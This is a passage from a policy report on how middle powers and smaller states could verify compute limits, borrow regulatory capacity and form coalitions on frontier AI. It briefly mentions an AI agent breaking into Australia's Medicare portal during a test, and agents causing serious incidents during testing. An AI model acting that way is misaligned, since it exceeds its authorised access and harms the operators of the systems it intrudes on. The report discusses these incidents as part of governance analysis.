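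Both governments also know too little about their own developers, which would make it hard for either to assure anyone else about what those developers are doing. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no US federal law requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that China divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical staff.

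An article in War on the Rocks raises the more basic objection that improving one part of a verification system can make another worse. More monitoring gives more assurance but also reveals more strategic information. If the inspected state then restricts the monitoring, the other side is left with doubts, which its domestic opponents can use to demand still more. Better analysis does not solve this problem, because an AI system that finds more violations in power or network data can also infer more secrets from them.

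The limit may also become outdated. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so the parties would have to keep lowering the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the limit falls, since registered chips remain traceable even in small numbers. Even perfect compliance might not bring safety because, as Baker and colleagues stress, a model that stays under an agreed number of operations can still be harmful.

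### What a state can do without their consent

A state without frontier developers can begin with the data centres on its own soil. It can enter the buildings and demand records under its own laws, and it can require a power meter as a condition of a building permit or grid connection. Japan could practise these checks on the cluster that Noetra plans. At the speed in the example, the cluster's 27,500 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about eleven days. The European Commission could write similar conditions into the contracts for its planned computing sites.

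Less than a fifth of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China, so inspections by host governments would miss most frontier training. These inspections would matter more if the two powers agreed on a limit, because a developer could otherwise move a prohibited training run to the Gulf or Southeast Asia. Host governments would then enforce a rule that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily enforce by itself.

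A country that hosts data centres may not want to verify how they are used. The UAE, for example, depends on American export licences for the chips in its data centres. If it demanded a customer's training records, the customer could choose another country and the US could delay the next chip delivery. Measuring power use is easier to justify, because it reveals nothing about the code and a host that supplies the electricity already has a good reason to measure it.

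Supplier states can share production records. Taiwan and South Korea know, or could require companies to tell them, how many chips and memory stacks leave their factories. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks, and the declared chips account for 100,000 fewer stacks than the factories shipped. The missing stacks could have gone into 12,500 chips, enough for almost four runs of 10²⁵ operations at once. Some of the stacks may be faulty or in storage, so the gap would justify questions but would not prove a violation. The method would miss chips that China makes with its own memory. Companies would also have to reveal their customers' orders, and the United States would probably welcome records about China more than records about American developers.

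A government can also buy commercial satellite images, collect intelligence and protect whistleblowers who reach its territory. Even a small state could protect whistleblowers with little money, if it were willing to anger a great power. Entering American or Chinese data centres, installing meters in them, re-running computations and interviewing staff there all require the host government's consent. Monitors built into Nvidia's chips would, in practice, require the US government's consent, because Nvidia is an American company.

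These steps can reveal a large undeclared site, and they make it harder to move work abroad. None of them lets a state certify that the United States or China is obeying a limit.

### The neutral-inspector proposal

Some supporters of verification want middle powers to do more than monitor from outside. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals with about $10 million to distribute, names them as possible "neutral parties for agreement verification". They might inspect both sides or operate the inspection equipment.

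Past treaties offer limited support for inspection by a neutral country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation in 47% of cases. The study distinguished between inspection by the parties, by a new organisation and by an existing one, but did not count neutral countries separately. If the United States and China made a bilateral deal, the usual arrangement would be for each to send its own inspectors. Each would trust them more than a neutral country's inspectors and would learn more from them.

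Another problem is that few of the states that could do the work are neutral. Britain's AISI is the strongest testing institute among them, but it works closely with its American counterpart, and the two have assessed a Chinese model together. Japan, South Korea and Australia are American allies. Singapore has a better claim because it has brought American and Chinese researchers together on AI safety, but it was also a founding member of Pax Silica. Beijing could reasonably object to any of them. It might prefer Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa, but their governments have shown less technical capacity, and Washington could have doubts about them. It might help to pair a specialist from a country Beijing trusts with one from a country Washington trusts, though the two could disagree about every ambiguous reading.

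A middle power could afford skilled staff, since Britain already spends several times as much on AISI as the United States spends on its counterpart. But AISI's staff test models, and an inspectorate would also need engineers who understand chips, networks and power systems. Inspectors at the international nuclear and chemical weapons bodies earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons body also limits most staff to seven years, which drives away experienced people. If an AI inspectorate copied this rule, the staff it trained could leave to work for the companies it inspects.

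A neutral inspector is still a third party with possible access to secrets, which Chatham House says China cannot accept. A middle power with its own AI companies might be tempted to use what it learned. A state without such companies would have less motive, but a foreign intelligence service might find its computers easier to break into. The best protection is to limit what the inspector learns. A sealed device could process the data inside the data centre and report only whether the work matched the declaration.

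Both sides would have to trust that device. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, suggests one way to build that trust. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed state may inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply one of its own. Under a similar rule, American and Chinese engineers could take apart a random sample of the devices before a neutral body installed the rest.

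The inspector's independence would be most at risk after it found a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have not requested special inspections when the suspect had a powerful patron. Under an AI agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power, able to cut off the inspector's access to models, chips or export markets. The researchers therefore suggest that unusual readings should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. They also recommend creating a new international organisation rather than using an existing one. Its staff could come from many countries, and its findings would be harder to dismiss as one government's opinion. Middle powers could pay for much of it and supply many of the specialists, without either great power having to rely on a single neutral country.

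Middle powers could also help before there is a treaty. One could host the data centre where inspectors re-run samples of training, or let Chinese and American engineers test meters and taps together on its own machines. It could run these tests on open-weight models, so neither side would have to supply a secret one. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. In a joint experiment during the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists developed methods for checking nuclear limits, which helped later negotiations.

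## How smaller states borrow and pool capacity

Most countries cannot spare the engineers, chips and money needed to host a laboratory for verification research. A middle power that lacks testers can hire some, as Canada is doing. A smaller state that did so would still have little to bargain with, because its market is small. A developer would not spend $1 billion a year on a safety measure to keep a market worth $20 million, however large the regulator's budget was.

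Smaller states also rarely get to test a closed model before its release. Their few specialists may have to draft laws, advise on purchases and attend international meetings, and a minister who wants to hire more must compete for money with clinics, schools and power lines. Some of the clearest examples of how to manage with limited capacity come from countries that are not small, such as the United Arab Emirates and Switzerland, but poorer states could copy much of what they do.

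### Draft laws without a regulator

Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted laws that would impose duties on developers, and South Africa has drafted a policy meant to lead to new institutions. None of the four had adopted its draft by 30 July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey. Kenya and South Africa have since had further setbacks.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create a commissioner who could investigate complaints, impose penalties and make companies change how their algorithms work, according to *Kenya's Senate Debates AI Bill That Would Criminalize Deepfakes*. The commissioner would also keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use. The largest fine, 5 million shillings (roughly $39,000), is trivial for a foreign developer. The bill also allows prison sentences of up to two years, which would worry programmers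 in Kenya much more than those abroad. HapaKenya's *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports that critics fear local companies using foreign models could not supply the audit trails the bill requires. The objection seems fair, since the foreign developer holds many of the relevant records.

The bill came from a single nominated senator, Karen Nyamu. It reached the Senate while the ICT ministry was still consulting on a national AI policy, as Orembo (2026) notes in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*. On 7 October the Senate's ICT committee recommended that the bill not proceed until that policy was ready, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. The committee was also concerned that the penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation, Ngugi (2026) reports in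 *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. The Senate listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November but had published no outcome by 1 December.

In November, Kenya's High Court set a deadline of 13 May 2027 for completing the country's AI laws and policies. The ministry's draft policy, published in July, proposes a national council with jurisdiction over foreign AI systems whose outputs people use in Kenya. That would formally cover most frontier models, but the council would have the same difficulty as the commissioner in making a foreign company comply.

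Nigeria's November 2025 bill would require providers to assess and evaluate their systems. A regulator would accredit AI auditors, and the minister would publish a yearly report on compliance. The bill contains no prohibitions and no duty to report incidents. It was still in committee at the end of July.

A Chilean bill with four mandatory evaluation provisions has been before the legislature since May 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to advance in its present form. One described the government's revised text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill. Chile's difficulty is therefore as much political as technical, and more specialists alone would not have been enough to pass the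 bill.

South Africa published its draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026. Two weeks later the news outlet News24 found that some of the academic journals it cited did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) reports that communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy. He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

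At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft national AI policy were fictitious, according to TechCentral's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. Checking them required patience, not expertise, so the episode is better evidence of poor supervision in the ministry than of a shortage of AI specialists. The department suspended two officials and appointed a seven-member panel to review the text, Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* reports. The January target has since slipped, and the public will not see a new draft before March 2027, according to *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026). Until then the country has its AI policy framework of August 2024, which is expected to shape the next draft, according to Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It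 All*. Schwab and colleagues found no South African provision on general-purpose AI within the scope of their study.

South Africa's withdrawn draft would have created seven new institutions, including a National AI Safety Institute. With only ten AI specialists each, they would have needed 70 in total, more than the entire staff of the EU's AI safety unit, which has a little over 40 people. In July the official in charge of the redraft told TechCentral that the department was reconsidering the seven institutions and would leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. Khusela Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee, wants to strengthen existing regulators instead, including those for communications, competition and consumer protection.

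States that cannot staff a new regulator have four main substitutes.

| Substitute | Whom it reaches | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing supervisors | Licensed companies, such as banks and telecoms operators | Training for current staff; audits that companies pay for | Companies without a licence, usually including the developer |
| Public purchasing | Companies that sell to the government | Staff to write and check contract terms | Private use; sellers that can do without the contract |
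| Another jurisdiction's law | Developers that sell there | Very little | The state has no say over the rules or their enforcement |
| A regional body | Open-weight models, and closed ones if developers agree | A share of staff and computing | Members still have to act on the results |

### Supervisors with existing powers

Banks tend to follow a central bank's advice even when it is not law, because the central bank can take away their licences. In 2026 the UAE's central bank issued guidance telling financial institutions to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI providers every year. An expert on the UAE told Schwab and colleagues that the risk of losing a licence makes this guidance work like binding law.

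Each bank can require a cybersecurity review in its contracts, so the central bank does not need to contact the developer. A provider that refuses may lose the bank as a customer. As supervisor, the central bank has to train some of its staff, but the banks can pay for the reviews. However, a cybersecurity review would not show whether a model helps someone make a weapon, and a single bank is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer to open its training records.

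The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a free zone with its own commercial laws, uses data protection law instead. Its 2023 regulations contain two conditional bans on commercial uses of AI, the only binding provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in the UAE. In 2026 the centre added a way to check whether the conditions are met. Its data protection commissioner already had the power to accredit certification bodies, and the new framework applies that power to AI systems. Other countries could likewise revive unused rules by giving someone the job of checking compliance. However, the DIFC's rules cover only part of one city's economy, and in June 2026 the UAE also established a new federal authority for AI and data with enforcement powers.

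Most borrowed powers do not cover the general-purpose model itself. Schwab and colleagues found 97 provisions in instruments that govern a single sector, such as finance or health. Only four, three in Singapore and one in Britain, involve evaluating the general-purpose model, and none is enforceable. The stronger provisions apply to systems that banks, courts or online platforms already use.

A recommendation can change what companies do. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but a Chilean expert told researchers that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. The expert thought that sectoral authorities keep up with the technology better than a legislature can, but acknowledged that relying on them means fewer elected representatives have a say.

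Supervisors acting separately can produce conflicting rules. Kenya's central bank has drafted guidelines under which banks should consider bias and whether they can explain an AI system's decisions. The Media Council requires editors to disclose AI-assisted content, and the judiciary has its own draft policy. Two lawyers at the firm Bowmans, quoted in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, see momentum in this activity but worry about harmonising the rules. A small coordinating office could work out common definitions at much lower cost than a new regulator.

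### Conditions in public contracts

A government that buys an AI system for its tax office can demand safety evidence in the contract without passing a law, as Japan does with its check sheets. Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by Leicht, who separates conditions that specify the evidence a supplier must produce from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. Leicht considers favouring domestic suppliers a first step towards protectionism that would entrench a country's disadvantage. Schwab and colleagues found no government in their study that had adopted conditions of this kind.

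A smaller state could ask a developer for evidence it has already prepared for someone else. Developers of the most capable models have to test them for the EU, so a ministry in Accra or Lima could request a summary of the results with little extra work for the seller. The ministry would not have to repeat the tests, but it would need someone who can recognise a weak answer. Two or three trained officials could do this for the whole government. They would also need a list of the systems that public bodies use, which the government can compile without waiting for a law like Kenya's.

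The size of the contract limits what the buyer can demand. If a government buys 5,000 licences at $30 a month, the seller earns $1.8 million a year. That may be enough to get the seller to fill in a questionnaire or promise to report faults within a day, but not to retrain a model. A contract also gives the government no control over free chatbots that citizens use at home, or over a developer's other activities. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was researching medical spending for a test, so a purchasing contract would probably not have covered the intrusion.

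### Switzerland's reliance on EU law

Switzerland has no binding law on general-purpose AI. An expert who reviewed Schwab and colleagues' findings says this is because the country relies on the EU's AI Act. Swiss developers with customers in the EU must comply with the Act. If an American developer makes a model itself safer to meet EU requirements, Swiss users benefit too.

The arrangement costs the Swiss government little but gives it no control over how well the rules protect Swiss users. The government cannot use the Act to demand a developer's records, and the AI Office does not answer to it. If the AI Office restricted a dangerous model in the EU, the developer could keep selling it in Switzerland unless the Swiss government also acted. When the EU amends the Act, as it did with the Digital Omnibus, Swiss users' protection can change without a vote in the Swiss parliament.

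In February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to prepare draft legislation by the end of 2026. Ratification alone would not fill this gap, because the convention deals with AI systems in general and, as Schwab and colleagues read it, creates no duties aimed at general-purpose models.

Relying on the EU is riskier for countries farther away, because a developer may offer them a different version of its product or weaker filters. These countries could make themselves more useful to the AI Office by sending it evidence. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could keep its own database of serious incidents, using the harm categories in the EU's code of practice, and share it with the office. The EU could then use its power to question the developer. It would still choose which cases to pursue, and the researchers warn that the better-resourced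 partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda and the methods.

### Sharing testers across a region

A test of whether a model can write malicious code need not be repeated in every capital. Suppose that a basic testing unit costs $5 million a year, and that each country spends another $0.2 million on tests in its own languages and public services. If n countries share the unit equally, each pays, in millions of dollars,

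5/n + 0.2.

In an illustrative costing, a country working alone pays $5.2 million, each of five members pays $1.2 million, and each of ten pays $0.7 million. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, so a group could start without waiting for a whole continent to agree. The unit would still have well under a tenth of the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, so it should not try to test everything.

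A regional unit could start by testing open-weight models with the British institute's free software. Tests in regional languages would be more original, since a filter that blocks a dangerous request in English may miss it in Hausa or Khmer. Developers that would ignore each member state alone might also listen to a regional unit, although they could still refuse it access to closed models.

Regional organisations have so far found it easier to agree on documents than to pay for tests. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, published a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024, and its leaders backed creating an AI safety network in October 2025. The strategy and the guide can help ministries agree on terms, but a testing body also needs a budget, permanent staff and computers.

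An expert from Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development across the continent, and one from Sri Lanka's computer emergency response team contributed to the report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh. The report proposes cooperation to give more countries usable evaluation tools, standard methods and public case studies. It also finds clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks and rehearse for incidents across borders. Emergency response teams could probably fill some of these gaps soonest, because they already exchange warnings about cyber attacks. A joint exercise needs a few days of staff time and a realistic scenario, but not access to a frontier model.

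Countries can also look for help outside their region. Kenya belongs to the international network of AI institutes, and South Africa has signed the agreement to establish the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization. In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI to assess existing research. Its assessments can greatly reduce the amount of research a small ministry has to read, but the panel does not test specific systems, such as one that a country's hospitals are about to buy.

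A regional unit might recruit the few specialists its members have, leaving nobody in their ministries to read its reports. Its findings would also have no legal effect unless each member had a supervisory authority or purchasing office that could act on them. Members could reduce both problems by lending staff to the unit for a year or two and then taking them back.

### Frontier risks and other priorities

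Schwab and colleagues observe that much AI policy in the countries they studied aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through computing power, skills and local-language models, and that many governments find this more pressing than reducing risks. There is a good case for putting benefits first. A smaller state can do almost nothing to make a frontier model safer, while money spent on electricity, internet connections or teachers helps people whatever happens at the frontier. Safety rules can also be expensive for a young industry, as Kenya's critics argue. And a government that sees AI profits go abroad while jobs disappear at home may reasonably regard rogue models as someone else's concern.

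Malonza, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that the countries least equipped to report incidents and spot patterns would also find a failure hardest to absorb. Low adoption offers only limited protection, because an attacker can use a frontier model against a country whose citizens rarely use one. If most people pay for food through a single mobile-money company, an attack on that company could stop trade within hours.

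The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of spending. A smaller state has little influence over the probability that a model causes or assists an attack, but it can reduce the damage. Suppose that a backup payment system costs $1 million a year and would reduce the loss from a major outage by $200 million. It pays for itself if the probability of such an outage is above

$1 million / $200 million = 0.5% a year.

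An ordinary hacker, a storm or a software fault could also cause the outage, so the government can justify the expense without a precise forecast of AI risk.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also give smaller states a way to set priorities among the risks. They find that crime, false information and failures in critical systems are already causing considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. They recommend responding quickly to frequent harms and testing before deployment where the consequences could be irreversible. A smaller state can handle much of the response itself but has to rely mainly on others for the testing.

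Access and development should therefore receive most of the money. Backups, incident exercises and a few trained officials are also worth funding because they are affordable and useful even if the worst forecasts prove wrong. A national laboratory for testing frontier models would be much harder to justify while developers could refuse it access and ignore its results.

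## Joint action and proposals for a coalition

A developer that can ignore one smaller state might listen to twenty governments that want the same thing. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre and Finnish president Alexander Stubb launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal backed by 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls on developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

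The call is not binding. It creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would count as a threshold, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories describe testing as mandatory but address the demand to companies. Only governments can make testing mandatory, and the signatories do not promise to do so. Stubb and Støre chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Stubb would like a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open to avoid alienating governments that distrust the UN.

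### Who has joined what

| Initiative | Who joined | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | 61 initial signatories, including China and India but not the US or UK | Open, inclusive and ethical AI; nothing specific on testing |
| REAIM summit on military AI, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present, including the UK and Canada but not the US or China | Human responsibility for weapons, risk assessments and testing |
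| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, China and the UK | Voluntary cooperation, mainly on access to AI and its benefits |
| Norway–Finland call, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Support for testing, shared incident reports and exploring a new institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, several developers and civil-society groups | Common evaluation methods, published results and better incident warnings |
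| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to every UN member | Discussion, without binding decisions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members | Cooperation on developing and governing AI in a China-led body |

InfoCom reports that 22 countries backed the September call, but 22 is the number of signatories. They include both Finland's president and its prime minister, as well as European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries.

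France did not join the September call, but President Emmanuel Macron organised a meeting on 9 November. About fifty people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety, whose signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, drawing on the international network of AI institutes, and to publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, help qualified outsiders evaluate their models and have a way of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

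Macron said he had obtained commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Yet *Macron trommelt internationale Akteure zusammen* reports that the only states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing, as did US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. No official EU representative was on the participants' list, although the European Commission can already fine developers under the AI Act. The signatories set no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

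The Paris Call still adds to the September text because developers signed it, so an AI institute that a signatory turns away can, in principle, cite the developer's own promise. Developers have made similar promises before. Olson recalls in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that large companies agreed to tests with the new institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024. She considers the Paris declaration of February 2025 a step down from these commitments, but the United States refused to sign it anyway.

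The UN's Global Dialogue has the widest membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the scientific panel, and scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Smaller states get a hearing there that they mostly did not get at Macron's meeting, but a forum of 193 governments is poorly suited to examining a model or a confidential incident. China's organisation offers developing countries cooperation that does not depend on Washington. South Africa has signed both its founding agreement and the September call, so governments do not have to treat the two as rival camps.

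### Military AI

Most market laws, including those of the EU and South Korea, exclude military AI. The main intergovernmental forum on military AI is Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 countries endorsed non-binding principles on human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Around 60 countries had endorsed the texts of the two earlier summits.

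Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind rivals that reject them. A country can reduce this fear by signing principles that leave its weapons programmes intact. The UK signed such principles in A Coruña and also plans to develop military AI with Norway. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers pledge to explore joint development and testing by the British Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI.

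REAIM is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept limits on frontier models. It could still help them agree on who is responsible for an AI system's actions and how to test the system before use.

### Six governments' choices

The September call does not state why each government signed, and few governments have explained a decision not to sign. A government's alliances, trade, military interests and need for chips suggest its reasons but cannot prove them.

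The **United Kingdom** did not sign the Paris declaration in February 2025 because, a spokesperson said, it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The September 2026 text is more specific and calls for work in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads, but the UK was not an original signatory. AISI's early access to American models gives British ministers a reason to avoid offending Washington. Britain will also chair the G20 in 2027 and may not want to start its presidency having signed a text that the United States has not accepted. But it does not always follow the United States, and it signed in A Coruña when Washington would not. It also seems to prefer working arrangements, such as its 12 November agreement with Norway to share testing practices between AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway.

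Canada joined the September call, the Paris Call and the A Coruña text. In a speech in Davos in January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney had argued that the old international order had ruptured and that middle powers negotiating alone with a great power do so from weakness. He proposed different coalitions for different issues, each made up of countries with enough in common on that issue. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning great powers and giant cloud companies. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so its decision to join is some evidence that trade dependence does not keep governments from signing. That evidence is limited, because the texts contain nothing that would cost an American company a sale in Canada, and Canada has no binding law of its own on frontier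 models.

**Singapore**'s prime minister, Lawrence Wong, is one of the few leaders who gave reasons for signing. He wrote that Singapore wants to benefit from AI, but that the risks cross borders and effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The text is voluntary, doesn't call for a pause and blames no one by name, which suits a country that depends on trade with both great powers and was a founder of Pax Silica. Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the UAE also signed, although the newspaper calls Singapore the only Asian signatory.

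The **UAE** has more at stake in chips, because its data centres need American export licences. The September call limits neither computing power nor exports, so the UAE could support it without risking those licences. Of the seven founders of Pax Silica, Australia and Singapore signed the call, while the United States, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Israel did not. Close technological ties with the United States may discourage countries from signing, but they do not rule it out.

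**India** co-hosted the 2025 Paris summit and signed its declaration. It then hosted the 2026 summit, where it won support from both the United States and China for a text mostly about spreading AI's benefits. It was absent from both autumn texts. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and needs foreign chips for its data centres. It borders two nuclear-armed rivals and has been cautious about endorsing limits on military AI. Its domestic AI rules are voluntary. All this would explain some reluctance about mandatory tests, though the Indian government may simply prefer forums that it helped to shape.

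**Brazil** is the hardest to explain. Its AI bill is one of the more demanding outside the EU, so the testing demands should not have put it off. When it hosted the BRICS group of emerging economies in July 2025, the leaders called for AI governance centred on the UN. Brazil may therefore have thought that a text drafted by two Nordic governments was the wrong way to begin. But South Africa and the UAE also belong to BRICS, and both signed. Fear of losing chip supplies is an unlikely explanation, because Brazil has fewer ties to the American chip industry than either Singapore or the UAE.

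### Market access in return for tests and audits

Four proposals would go further than any of these texts. LaForge and Orr suggest that a coalition require testing and audits for access to its markets. A developer would have to show that qualified evaluators had examined its model before customers in member countries could use it.

To make this work, members would need to agree on which tests a model must pass and whose audits they trust. They would also need legal powers to keep out a developer that refuses to comply, and a rule for what happens when an update changes a model that has already passed. The EU has the most relevant law, but it has not yet used its power to restrict a frontier model. Canada, Australia and Singapore would need new laws.

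Apart from its size, such a coalition has the advantage that its members can lower a developer's cost of complying by accepting one another's audits. In the threat model for refusing access, set out earlier, the developer compares that cost with its expected loss of revenue. If twenty countries each required their own $50 million test, the developer would pay $1 billion, whereas a single test accepted by all twenty would cost it $50 million. At the lower cost, even a modest threat might be enough, and the developer would also benefit from not having to deal with twenty regulators. Mutual recognition would need careful supervision, however, because every member would be relying on the least careful auditor that the group accepts.

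The plan works only if developers value the combined market enough to accept the conditions, members accept the disruption a ban would cause, and Washington tolerates it. It would also apply only to models that companies want to sell, so it would not have covered Mythos Preview. Several of the year's worst incidents were caused by agents during testing, and a condition on sale could catch such behaviour only if the audit covered how the company runs its internal tests.

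### A treaty to deter superintelligence

Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations that campaign on AI safety, want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every field. They argue that the only alternative for states without frontier developers is a "vassal's wager", in which they ally with one superpower and hope that it controls the technology and then respects its allies.

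Under the proposed treaty, members would agree on research that nobody may conduct and join a system for verifying compliance. They would restrict exports of AI chips and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties for crossing a red line would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty together, so the target could not easily retaliate against one of them alone. In extreme cases, members could treat the prohibited research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

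The treaty would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The September signatories, counting the whole EU, produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 770 million people, or 9% of its population. Adding India alone would take them past the population threshold. Without India, even adding Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil would leave them just short. A treaty joined only by the usual group of rich democracies could therefore not take effect. This is a useful safeguard against a club that claims to speak for the world, but it makes the coalition much harder to assemble.

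The strategy depends on each superpower eventually preferring membership to isolation. If one joined, the other would face an even larger coalition. The organisations admit that timing matters, because economic penalties may stop working once a government believes that superintelligence is within reach and that winning would outweigh any losses. Members would then have to consider using force against a nuclear power. They would have little support in international law, since the UN Charter recognises self-defence against an armed attack, and few governments would accept that a training run counts as one.

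### A coalition without every country

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a related fear but proposes a coalition with different members. Its critics object that if only some countries halted AI development, less careful ones would overtake them. MIRI replies that a halt can work without every country joining if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

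Members would first gather their own chips in monitored data centres. They would then stop selling chips and chipmaking machines to non-members and bar them from training models remotely on members' computers. As their existing chips wore out or became obsolete, non-members would fall further behind. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or staff prohibited research anywhere. To attract new members, the coalition would offer supervised computing for beneficial uses and help poorer states pay for monitoring. A state could leave only after a year in which it helped to neutralise its dangerous assets.

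MIRI acknowledges several ways this could fail. A few researchers who move abroad can take valuable knowledge with them, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a forbidden project needs. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut those that pay for compliance. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with states that seek dangerous technology, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. MIRI believes one unsafe superintelligence is enough for catastrophe, and by that standard a similar record would be a failure.

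MIRI's claim about partial membership does not mean that middle powers can act alone, because MIRI expects the United States and China to join early and bear much of the initial cost of monitoring. If both joined, the states left out would have few chips. Without them, a coalition of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could withhold chipmaking machines, chips and memory, but American companies would still own most of the computing power already installed. The September signatories could withhold less, since they include the Netherlands but none of the three Asian suppliers.

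### Support for the United States in return for access

Forethought proposes that middle powers help the United States in its rivalry with China, which is almost the opposite of a deterrence treaty. In return, American companies would give them frontier AI on the same commercial terms as customers at home, and their armed forces would receive access comparable to that of the US military. Besides supply threats and kill switches, it proposes milder steps. Countries could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, buy shares in developers after they list on the stock market, and use AI so widely that cutting them off would cost the companies a lot. Forethought does not recommend that middle powers build their own frontier models.

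Its economic argument is that access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI becomes valuable when people combine it with factories, skills, brands and business relationships. Forethought expects AI companies to capture only part of the gains, and most of those other assets lie outside the United States. If a is the share of the gains that AI companies capture and b the share of the other assets located abroad, the part that goes to other countries is roughly

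(1 − a) × b.

If the AI companies take 30% and 70% of the other assets are abroad, other countries receive 49%. The result depends on what "most" means. If the AI companies took 49% and 51% of the other assets were abroad, other countries would receive only 26%. One or two dominant developers could also raise their prices and take a much larger share, which is why Forethought wants several companies to compete.

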